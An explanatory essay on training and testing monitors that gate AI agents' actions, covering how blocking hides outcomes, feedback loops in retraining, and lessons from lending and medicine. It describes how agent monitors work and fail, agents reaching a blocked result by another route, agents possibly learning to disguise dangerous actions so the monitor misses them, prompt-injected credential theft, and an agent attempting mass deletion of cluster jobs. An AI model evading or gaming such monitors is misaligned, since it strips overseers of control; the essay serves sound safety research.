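# Training and testing monitors for catastrophic AI actions when the safeguard prevents the outcomes they must learn from

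## How a safeguard hides the outcomes its monitor needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or changing settings on other machines. Some actions do irreversible damage, so companies that deploy agents often use a gate, a safeguard that allows or blocks an action before it executes. The gate relies on a monitor, a model (usually another language model) that scores how dangerous the proposed action is.

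Developers would normally improve such a monitor by comparing its scores with what happened next, but a gate often makes this impossible. When the gate blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. A gate that works well prevents most harmful outcomes, so the record lacks most of the examples developers need to train the monitor and measure how often it is right.

Lenders, courts and hospitals have long faced versions of this problem. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it can find out by lending to a few applicants it would otherwise reject and accepting some bad loans. Doing the same with AI agents, by allowing some actions the safeguard would block, could cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome so severe and irreversible that even one is unacceptable for the sake of learning.

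### A gate in use: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a gate called auto mode. Before it existed, users either approved actions one at a time or switched the checks off. Approval had become a reflex. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

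Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, describes the order of the checks. The user's own rules apply first and decide most of the actions they match. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the working directory then pass without review, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else, especially shell commands and web requests, goes to the monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

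Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first answers only yes or no. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same input and reasons in writing before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms. The input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results because a hostile file or web page could contain instructions. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern, which the classifier blocks. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

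When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not work around the block. The agent usually continues. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user must approve actions manually again. For runs with no user present, Anthropic's engineers originally had the process end at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

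OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer path after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. There is no record of what the 7 denied actions would have done if they had run.

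Some monitors review an agent's actions without holding them for approval first. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop the conversation. By then an action may already have completed, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. This arrangement yields more data on outcomes than a gate, which blocks actions before they run, because any harm that occurs can be recorded. However, it is suitable only for harms that can be caught late. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which introduces a commercial gate for coding agents, explains that a monitor can catch an agent overstating its research results some seconds or minutes late, but must stop private data from reaching the public internet beforehand because the data is so hard to get back. Gates therefore tend to be used where the outcomes would be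 worst, which leaves those outcomes missing from the data.

### What the operator can count

Take a gate that checks 1,000,000 actions. If all of them executed, 1,000 would do harm. The gate blocks 4,000 actions, of which 900 are harmful. (The numbers are invented. The block rate of 4 in 1,000 is on the high side; Apollo Research puts its own gate's below 1 in 1,000.)

| | Harmful if executed | Harmless if executed | Total |
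|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 3,100 | 4,000 |
| Allowed | 100 | 995,900 | 996,000 |
| All actions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The operator, the organisation that runs the gate, knows every number in the "Allowed" row if every harm that occurs comes to light. It knows only the total for the "Blocked" row.

Of the 996,000 executed actions, 100 caused harm, or about 1 in 10,000. The true rate is 1 in 1,000. Someone who judges the agent by its record will think it about ten times safer than it is, and might well conclude that the gate is hardly worth keeping.

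The gate's recall, the share of harmful actions that it blocks, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and its miss rate is the remaining 10%. Its precision, the share of blocked actions that would have been harmful, is 900 out of 4,000, or 22.5%. Both fractions depend on the 900, which the operator doesn't know. The recorded outcomes are consistent with any number from 0 to 4,000. If the number were 0, the gate would have blocked only harmless actions, and recall and precision would both be zero. If it were 4,000, precision would be 100% and recall would be 4,000 out of 4,100, or nearly 98%. The operator therefore can't tell from outcomes alone whether the gate is useless or excellent, so the error rates that Anthropic has published for auto mode come from judged and synthetic cases.

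### Two outcomes for every action

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of decisions, assigns every action two potential outcomes. Here, Y(allow) is the outcome if the gate allows the action and Y(block) is the outcome if the gate blocks it, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The operator can observe only the outcome of the decision the gate actually makes. For the 900 harmful actions that the gate blocked, Y(allow) is 1 and Y(block) is 0. For the 3,100 harmless ones, both are 0. The operator observes only Y(block) for these 4,000 actions, and therefore sees a 0 for each of them.

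If X stands for everything the log holds about an action, then a useful monitor estimates

P( Y(allow) = 1 | X ),

the probability that an action with this description does harm if it runs. A model trained on the bare record estimates something else, namely the probability that harm occurs with the gate in place. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, discuss the same confusion in courts, hospitals and welfare offices. A prediction that pools all past cases, whatever anyone decided in them, is brittle: it goes wrong once the pattern of decisions changes. For a monitor this is awkward, because the whole point of retraining it is to change the decisions.

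Two of the notation's assumptions matter here. The first, consistency, is that the recorded outcome of an allowed action is that action's Y(allow), which seems reasonable. The second, no interference, is that the verdict on one action does not change the potential outcomes of other actions. This is plausible for two loan applicants who are strangers in different towns, but much less plausible for two successive commands from the same agent.

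### Three ways to lose an outcome

The most obvious loss is the outcome label, the record of whether an executed action caused harm. When a safeguard blocks a command, the agent's log still has a row for it, but the outcome label is blank. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. In lending, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, repayment or default appears in the data only if the bank makes the loan. In hiring, a candidate's performance appears only if the firm hires the candidate.

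For a blocked action, the operator can only have a verdict label, which is somebody's judgement that the action was dangerous. Anthropic lists three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. In one, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of chips. The verdict in that case is hard to doubt, but it is still a judgement, and judgements about a gate's less dramatic blocks are more open to doubt.

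The second loss is harder to notice than a missing outcome, because the log records "no harm". In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from selective labels and call it an intervention effect, meaning that the decision itself changed the recorded outcome. For example, when doctors treat a patient early because a model rated her as high-risk, and she recovers, her file resembles that of someone who was never in danger. The same thing happens with a gate if a script marks every action as harmless unless an incident report mentions it, since nobody files an incident report about a deletion that didn't happen. The entry is correct that no harm occurred, but it records Y(block) in a column that everyone will take for Y(allow).

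How little separates the blank from the false zero is clear from the way Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome:

Y = Z · Y*

Here Y* is the outcome of interest, which for an agent is Y(allow), and Z is 1 if that outcome is observed and 0 if it isn't. When Z is 0, the product is 0 whatever the value of Y*. If the log keeps Z, an analyst can tell such a zero from an observed outcome of 0. If the log omits Z, the operator in the running example will compute a precision of 0 out of 4,000 and a recall of 0 out of 100, even though the gate prevented 900 harms.

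A gate can also hide the outcome when harm takes several steps. Apollo Research gives the example of an agent that is controlled by a prompt injection (instructions planted in content that the agent reads) and proposes to open a file of credentials. Opening the file leaks nothing, but the next step almost certainly would. If the gate blocks the agent from opening the file, the agent may never propose that next step. The outcome is then censored, meaning that the gate stopped the process before the outcome could occur. Censoring happens on a larger scale when a run of blocks ends a session, or when OpenAI's asynchronous monitor stops a conversation.

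Censoring differs from a missing label in two respects. First, executing the blocked action by itself would not reveal the outcome, since the operator would see only a file being read. Second, the later actions that matter are missing from the log entirely, and the table above has no row for them, because the agent never proposed them. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients leave a trial early, and have corrections for it. Apollo Research avoids part of the difficulty by having its monitor score the expected harm from letting the agent continue, instead of the action's immediate effect. This defines what the monitor should predict but doesn't supply the outcomes needed to check the prediction.

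All three losses are easy to confuse with rarity, but dangerous actions are scarce with or without a gate. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of them, so they test their reviewer on synthetic cases. Anthropic's collection of real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions has only 52 entries, because Claude first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody then has to capture and label it. More traffic would provide more examples, but the gate would still hide the same share of harms. With ten million actions in the running example instead of one million, the operator would observe 1,000 harms instead of 100, but 9,000 would be hidden instead of 900, and the visible rate would still be 1 in 10,000. Without a gate, a million actions would produce 1,000 harmful outcomes, which are still rare, but the operator could study all of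 them.

### Missing at random, and overlap

Statisticians often fill gaps in a record by using the cases they can observe to estimate similar ones they can't. This works only if two conditions hold, and an automatic gate tends to meet one but not the other.

The outcome is missing at random if, among actions with the same logged description X, the verdict Z gives no further information about whether the action would have done harm if allowed. In symbols, Y(allow) is independent of Z given X. Despite the name, the gate may block one kind of action far more often than another, as long as X includes everything that drives its choice.

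An action's propensity is the probability that it is allowed to execute. Ideally, the operator fixes and records this probability in advance. Overlap holds if every kind of action has a propensity above zero. Liu, Raji and colleagues use a stricter version, in which every kind of case has some chance of either decision, because they want to compare the two outcomes. A monitor has to predict only Y(allow), so only the chance of being allowed matters here.

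Now take a gate with a fixed threshold. The monitor computes a score s(X), and the gate allows the action if the score is below t and blocks it otherwise:

- for s(X) < t, the propensity is 1;
- for s(X) ≥ t, the propensity is 0.

Outcomes behind this gate are trivially missing at random, because two actions with the same description get the same verdict, so the verdict adds no information beyond the description. But the gate blocks every action from the threshold upward, so there is no overlap in that range and no executed action there can stand in for the blocked ones.

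Apollo Research's gate rates the severity of actions from 1 to 10, with a default threshold of 6. If it blocks automatically, without asking a user, the log may come to hold thousands of outcomes for actions rated 3 and none for actions rated 8. An analyst could extend the trend from the lower ratings upward, but that means guessing how harm grows with the score, and the log has no data to test that guess. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) observe in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when all the relevant information has been recorded. Automatic blocking at a fixed threshold is a very clear example of this problem.

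Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a real gate may be less sharp than this, but that does little to restore overlap. Unless someone measures each action's probability of getting through, the few that do can't be weighted properly against those that were blocked. For the actions the monitor flags with the most confidence, that probability may be practically zero.

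Deliberately randomizing which cases to accept would work better. Liu, Molinari and Velez describe a rule that draws a random number and accepts a case if the number falls below a probability set by X. This guarantees that outcomes are missing at random, but not that there is overlap, which requires every one of those probabilities to be above zero. Probably no operator would approve a nonzero probability of accepting an action that might wipe a hospital's records.

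### A reviewer who knows more than the log

The situation reverses when a person takes the gate's place. Overlap often holds, because people give different verdicts on cases that look the same on paper, but the missing-at-random assumption fails. Liu, Molinari and Velez attribute this to "soft information", such as interviews, documents or unlogged history, and Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a physician who relies on test results that the model never receives. With agents, an engineer might refuse to let Claude cancel a computing job because she remembers from a conversation at lunch that the job belongs to another team. The log would contain the command and her refusal, but not her reason.

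Suppose that 1,000 actions have identical log entries and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewer recognises 9 of the harmful actions and rejects them, along with 90 harmless ones that give her a bad feeling. The other 901 execute, and one does harm. The risk estimated from the log is therefore 1 in 901, but the true risk is 1 in 100 across all the actions and 9 in 99 among the rejected ones. Since about 90% of these actions execute, an analyst who checks for overlap will find no problem. Collecting more of the same data won't expose the error either, because the data don't record why the reviewer rejected the actions.

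A fully automatic gate can avoid this if the operator stores everything the monitor received as input. Auto mode's classifier, for instance, also gets a report on uncommitted work before certain destructive commands. If the log omitted that report, it would lack information that could have influenced the classifier's decision, just as it lacked the engineer's lunchtime conversation.

Even in auto mode, according to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, after which Claude may try it again. The record therefore includes some outcomes of actions above the threshold. These actions are probably safer than blocked actions in general, since users will mostly approve the ones they have reason to believe are safe.

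### An agent that takes another route

In the running example, Y(block) is always 0 because a blocked action does no harm. But a blocked agent doesn't usually stop, and it may reach the same end by other means. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the denial comes with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tracked how agents' tasks ended after a guardrail blocked an action. They tested the guardrail, AttriGuard, on 14 tasks in which text from outside conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome they were tracking occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the guardrail and 2 of 70 with it. The guardrail blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action, and after 12 of these the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked 9 proposals that the user had authorised, and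 the agent did not achieve the authorised result in any of those runs. "A block is a state transition, not the final outcome", they write. Fourteen tasks are too few to estimate how often agents get around a block, but they are enough to show that the guardrail's decision does not determine how a task ends.

Whether this is a problem for the definitions depends on what counts as the outcome. If we count only harm done by the action itself, Y(block) remains 0, and a later action that achieves the same end has its own row in the log and its own outcome. This breaks the assumption of no interference, since the later action would not exist without the verdict on the first. If we instead count any harm done by the end of the session, Y(block) can be 1, and where Y(allow) is also 1, the gate has only delayed the harm. The first definition is more practical for training a monitor that scores single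 actions, but the second seems more accurate for judging a gate's value. If the agents in the running example had found another way to do the same damage after 90 of the 900 correct blocks, recall would still be 90% by the first definition, but the gate would have prevented 810 harms, not 900.

The operator needs a log of attempts to see such detours. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking agents against formal rules, distinguishes attempts from effects, noting that a blocked request leaves the history of completed actions unchanged, although an audit log can retain it. An operator who stores only completed actions will see the second route but not the blocked first one.

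Blocked attempts are also hard to use as evidence, because agents repeat them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate with formally verified rules, and a small model that got no explanation for its denials produced 271 blocked calls for only 141 distinct actions. At that ratio, the 4,000 blocks in the running example would come from about 2,100 distinct actions, and an analyst who treated every block as separate evidence would be far too confident. When agents did get an explanation, they more often met the missing requirement, for example by obtaining the user's confirmation, and then issued the same call again. The second call's harmless outcome can't stand in for the first call's missing one, because the user had confirmed only the second. What the first call would have done without that confirmation is still unknown.

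## What happens when a monitor is retrained on the data its gate left behind

Suppose the operator in the running example retrains its monitor on the latest log after every million actions. Those million actions include 2,000 searches for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, 500 of which would do harm if executed. The gate blocks 1,900 of the searches, including 495 of the harmful ones. The other 100 execute, and 5 do harm.

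The true risk of a credential search is therefore 500 in 2,000, or 25%. If an operator drops the blocked actions from the training data because they have no outcome labels, 5 harms in 100 searches remain, which gives an estimate of 5%. If the log instead marks every blocked action as harmless, the estimate falls to 5 in 2,000, or 0.25%, a hundredth of the true rate.

The 5% harm rate is correct for the 100 searches that ran, but the new monitor errs when it applies that rate to the 1,900 that the gate blocked. The old monitor let the 100 through because something about them looked safe (perhaps the agent was searching a folder of test files). If the gate had blocked credential searches at random, about a quarter of the allowed ones would have done harm, and the estimate would have been about right. A gate that is better at picking out harmful actions therefore leaves more misleading data.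 A more discerning monitor might learn the 5% for test folders only, but it would then have no outcomes for the other searches and would have to guess.

Suppose the gate stays as strict as it is today on credential searches when the monitor puts their risk above 10%, and otherwise lets them all through. Both estimates fall below 10%, so in the next round all 2,000 searches run and 500 do harm. The log then shows the true rate of 25%, the next monitor trained on it makes the gate strict again, and the round after that produces another misleading log. Either operator learns of the mistake only through 495 extra harms, and if one of those is a catastrophe, the correction comes too late. A threshold of 3% would keep the gate strict for the operator who dropped the blocked actions, but not for the one who recorded them as harmless.

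A gate that responds by degrees does little better. Say the share of harmful searches it blocks is proportional to the monitor's estimate, with an estimate of 25% giving today's 99%. If the log marks blocked actions as harmless, the recorded rate in one round becomes the estimate for the next:

next estimate = 25% × (1 − 3.96 × current estimate)

| Round | Monitor's estimate | Harmful searches blocked | Harms |
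|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 99% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1% | 495 |
| 3 | 24.8% | 98% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 490 |
| 5 | 24.5% | 97% | 15 |
| Eventually | 12.6% | 50% | 251 |

The swings shrink by half only about every 70 rounds. When they end, the monitor's prediction matches the logged rate of 12.6%, so retraining changes nothing, even though half of the harmful searches get through. The early rounds also average about 250, so the harm is no lower once the swings end.

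*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for medical risk scores. It assumes that a higher score leads to a stronger intervention and that each new score replaces the last. There is then exactly one score that retraining leaves unchanged, the one that matches the risk recorded after the intervention it triggers. Repeated retraining settles on that score only if a small rise in the score lowers the recorded risk by less than the rise itself. Otherwise, the scores end up oscillating between two values. In the table, a rise of one point lowers the recorded risk by 0.99 points, so the estimates only just settle. The paper also assumes that each retraining ignores earlier data. Keeping the old logs would make the swings smaller, but those logs describe older agents, and the operator would have to decide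 how long to trust them.

### Performative prediction

Statisticians call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They instead let the data depend on the deployed model, writing D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then becomes what they call repeated risk minimisation:

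θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(t))

The loss measures how far predictions are from recorded outcomes. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, as happens at 12.6% in the table.

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. The loss must be strongly convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least γ). Its gradient must change at a rate of at most β as the data change. When the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution must move by at most ε. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

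A monitor built on a language model doesn't meet these conditions, because the loss of a large neural network is not bowl-shaped in its parameters. A hard threshold is also a problem because a tiny change in a score can flip the verdict and change the recorded outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such a monitor will stabilize with retraining.

Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that might not be good news. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. Another model might have a much smaller loss once deployed, but the operator would have to deploy it to find out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, and shows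 that such predictions are often undesirable. The monitor at the bottom of the table is accurate in this sense.

### When only the allowed actions have outcomes

This theory assumes that the operator sees an outcome for every case. That fits a log full of false zeros, which has an entry for every action, but not an operator who trains only on allowed actions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) covers the second case, using lenders who accept applicants above a fixed score. Accepted applicants correspond directly to actions the gate allows.

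They begin with a counterexample in which the population doesn't react to the model at all. In terms of a gate, there are two kinds of action, making up 90% and 10% of the traffic, and every action is harmless. The monitor has one adjustable number, θ, which runs from 0 to some maximum. When θ is 0, the monitor gives both kinds a 50% chance of being harmless. Raising θ increases that probability for the rare kind and decreases it for the common kind by the same amount. The gate allows any action that the monitor gives at least a 50% chance of being harmless.

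If the operator could see every outcome, the best setting of θ would be 0, since any increase loses more on the common kind of action than it gains on the rare kind. But a monitor with θ even slightly above 0 blocks every action of the common kind. The operator then sees outcomes only for the rare kind, all of them harmless, and a single round of retraining pushes θ to its maximum, as far from the best setting as the range allows.

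This error is the opposite of the one in the credential example. The retrained monitor gives its highest possible danger score to 90% of the traffic, though none of that traffic is dangerous. Training on allowed actions can make a gate too lax or too strict, depending on how the monitor generalizes to actions missing from its training data. The counterexample relies on a monitor too simple to score the two kinds of action separately. A large model could score them separately, but the data would not determine its score for the blocked kind.

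The remedy Valdrighi and colleagues propose is to keep the blocked cases in the training set and assume the worst about them. Suppose the operator can say that a blocked action's probability of harm lies between l and u. Write ℓ₀ for the monitor's loss if the action is harmless, and Δ for the difference in loss if it is harmful instead. At a harm probability of p, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + pΔ. This is a straight line in p, so its highest value lies at l or at u. The training loss for a blocked action is a smooth version of that maximum:

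ℓ₀ + log( e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ) )

The monitor still trains on the real outcomes of allowed actions, using the ordinary loss. If the operator knows nothing about a blocked action, l is 0 and u is 1, and the score that minimises the loss for that action is 50%. So a monitor that could tell the 1,900 blocked credential searches from the rest would score them at about 50%. That is twice the true average, but it is high enough to keep them blocked, which makes it a much safer error than a score of 5% or 0.25%.

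The theory also limits how far this procedure can stray. For a monitor that is a logistic regression, with feature vectors no longer than R, one round of retraining lands within

(R/γ) × the average of (u − l) over all actions, counting allowed ones as 0

of the model that complete outcomes would have produced. With limits of 0 and 1, the average is just the share of actions blocked, which is 0.4% over all traffic in the running example and 95% among credential searches. The small figure is less comforting than it looks, because γ may itself be tiny when nearly every action is harmless. Over many rounds the distance from the stable model stays within the largest one-round gap divided by 1 − εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is 0.9, the gap can grow tenfold. Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that their procedure converges, only that it stays in this neighbourhood.

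Assuming that similar cases carry similar risks can give better limits, which reduce the error. If the probability of harm can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases, a blocked case close to allowed ones must have a risk close to theirs. Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, where the model's scores changed applicants' credit ratings. The average gap between the limits for rejected applicants fell quickly to about 0.1 and ended at 0.08. The robust procedure came closer to the fully informed stable model than any alternative. A method that reuses data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted applicants alone.

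The weak point is L, which can't be estimated from accepted cases when the threshold is fixed. In one of their experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from a few applicants accepted at random. The method also suits credit scores much better than shell commands, because one wrong character in a path can turn the deletion of a temporary folder into the deletion of a home directory. An L that accounts for such changes could be so large that the limits go back to 0 and 1 for most blocked actions.

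### Victims of their own success

Early treatment leaves false zeros in hospital records, and these distort medical risk scores in the same way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for septic shock that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, explains that a new model developed from such records will underestimate the risk for untreated patients.

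Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect with records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly classifies as low-risk) after a single retraining. When they built a new death model after a kidney-injury model had been in use, the new model lost 8% to 15%. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using the first model had changed the data for the second. An operator could have the same problem after training a second monitor, say for data leaks, on traffic that has already passed through the first.

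Retraining can also reinforce a model's original prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model for allocating ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted survival below 10% don't get it. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they go without ECMO and die. When the hospital updates the model with these deaths, the prediction drops to 0%, and nobody learns whether better equipment could now save such patients.

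A gate does something similar if the operator counts every block as correct. Then 1,905 of the 2,000 credential searches, or 95%, appear harmful. The next monitor learns to imitate the last, and the 1,405 harmless searches that the gate blocked become examples of harm. This loop overestimates harm, so it is less dangerous than false zeros, but users frustrated by needless blocks may switch the gate off.

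### Why stable metrics say little

An operator might hope to notice these problems by tracking the monitor's accuracy after deployment. The two standard measures are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor is calibrated if its predicted rates of harm match the recorded rates. For example, a quarter of the actions it scores at 25% do harm.

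Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can do harm while its discrimination stays good or improves. In their example, a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all of its end-stage cancer patients decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited. Without it they die sooner, which widens the difference in survival between them and patients with slow-growing tumours, and the AUC rises.

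A gate that works should have the opposite effect and lower the monitor's measured AUC. The formal results cover a simple setting, in which a single yes-or-no feature decides the treatment and the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one. When a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, a falling AUC means that the model helped, and a rising AUC means that it did harm. In the running example, if the only score is the verdict itself, the AUC is about 0.95 when measured against what the actions would have done. Measured against a log that marks blocked actions as harmless, it is just under 0.5, about the same as random guessing. An operator who replaced the monitor because of the lower figure would be discarding a good monitor.

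They also show that if a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after deployment, then either it changed no decisions or it changed them only where the decision did not affect the outcome. For example, a monitor that predicts 25% for credential searches is calibrated before there is a gate. If the recorded rate is still 25% once the gate is running, the gate has prevented nothing.

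So if a monitor's metrics have held steady since launch, the gate may be doing nothing, or retraining may have fitted the monitor to its own effect, like the one that settled at 12.6%, which is perfectly calibrated on every new log. Falling metrics are also ambiguous, because they could mean that the gate works or that the monitor has stopped working. In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), the model never changed, but raising the probability of intervention by 0.16 made its recall look about 40% lower than it was and its precision about 65% lower.

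One measure that stayed correct in their analysis is the share of cases without an alert that turn out fine. For the gate, this is the share of allowed actions that do no harm, which is 995,900 out of 996,000, or 99.99%. But it hardly distinguishes a good gate from no gate, because 99.9% of actions would be harmless anyway. Ansari and colleagues can correct the other measures if they know how much the intervention reduces harm among those who receive it. A hospital can sometimes estimate that reduction from older records. For a gate, this means knowing how many of the 4,000 blocked actions were harmful, which is the missing number.

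*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the performance of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its discrimination (AUC) showed no systematic decline, but by the end it predicted an average mortality of 7.6% when the actual figure was 2.8%. Better anaesthesia and surgery may explain much of the gap, so this is weak evidence of a feedback loop. It does show that a model's AUC can stay steady even when its predicted risks are far off, which matters because a gate with a fixed risk threshold relies on those predictions.

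Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to measure outcomes directly, by giving the model to some randomly chosen doctors and withholding it from others. Liley and colleagues suggest, among other options, a hold-out set of cases where nobody acts on the score. Either method would break the loop, but using either one on a gate would mean letting dangerous actions run.

### What the agent learns behind a gate

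So far only the monitor has changed. But developers train agents too, and an agent that never experiences a catastrophe may forget how to avoid one. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) demonstrates this with deep Q-networks, early game-playing agents that use a neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each move. In one toy game, the agent earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. It soon learns to stay away from the edge. Falls then nearly disappear from its training data, the network drifts towards always moving uphill, and the agent falls again.

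Their solution was a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near and lowers the agent's reward accordingly. It learns from a permanent store of the moments before past catastrophes, which supplies half of every training batch. In the hill game, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Rewards rose in all three Atari games, but in one the agent lost lives about as often as before. The method also needs some catastrophes to fill the store, which would be empty if a gate had prevented every catastrophe from the beginning.

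We can only infer whether today's language-model agents forget in this way. Unlike those small networks, they were trained on text about deleted databases and leaked passwords, so they can know of such accidents without causing them. Further training behind a gate could still weaken their caution. If blocks carry no penalty, training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing dangerous actions, and it may come to rely on the gate to catch them. If the developers penalise blocks, the agent learns to avoid whatever the monitor flags, either by behaving more safely or by making the same action look harmless.

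Experiments and deployment records show that current agents often change course within a session after a block, as Codex did. Lasting changes through training are an extrapolation from this evidence. The monitor's retraining loop is also an extrapolation, based on theory and on simulations of hospitals and lenders. A monitor that learns from judged or synthetic cases, like those used to measure auto mode's published error rates, would not learn false zeros from its own log.

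If both loops occur, they will be hard to tell apart. Suppose the gate blocks 1,900 credential searches in one round and 600 in the next, after the developers have retrained both the agent and the monitor. The agent may be attempting fewer searches, it may have learned to disguise them, or the monitor may have become less sensitive. Running an old monitor on the new actions could help identify the third case, but it would not reveal disguised searches that the old monitor also misses.

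## Releasing a few blocked actions at known probabilities

None of the misleading logs in the last section show what a blocked action would have done. An operator can fill part of this gap by releasing a few blocked actions, chosen at random with known probabilities, and recording what they do when they run. Payment companies have used this method against card fraud, where they can set aside money in advance to cover mistakes.

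### Stripe's worse model

Stripe handles card payments for online businesses and blocks charges that its model scores as likely fraud. When a fraudulent charge goes through, the cardholder usually notices within a couple of months and disputes it, and the dispute serves as the outcome label. A blocked charge gets no such label because there is no payment to dispute.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Michael Manapat described how blocking fraud made it harder for Stripe to train its next fraud model. Stripe trained the first model on charges from January to September 2013, validated it on October's charges, and began blocking every charge that scored above 50 out of 100. It left out November and December to give disputes time to arrive. A year later, it trained a new model with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, but this one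 did much worse in validation and then in production. Manapat attributes the drop to the 2014 data, which Stripe collected while the first model was already blocking fraud. He thinks the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters changing their methods.

In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Leela Senthil Nathan, also of Stripe, says that a model trained only on charges that Stripe allowed would "forget" how to detect the charges Stripe blocked. Manapat writes in the abstract of an earlier talk that such a model is biased towards the kinds of fraud its predecessor missed.

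Stripe's first remedy was to let through 5% of the charges it would have blocked, chosen uniformly at random. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. Of a million charges, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of these are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each released charge represents 20 charges that scored above 50, so the model flagged an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Its precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. When Stripe trains the next model, it gives each released charge a weight of 20 and every other allowed charge a weight of 1.

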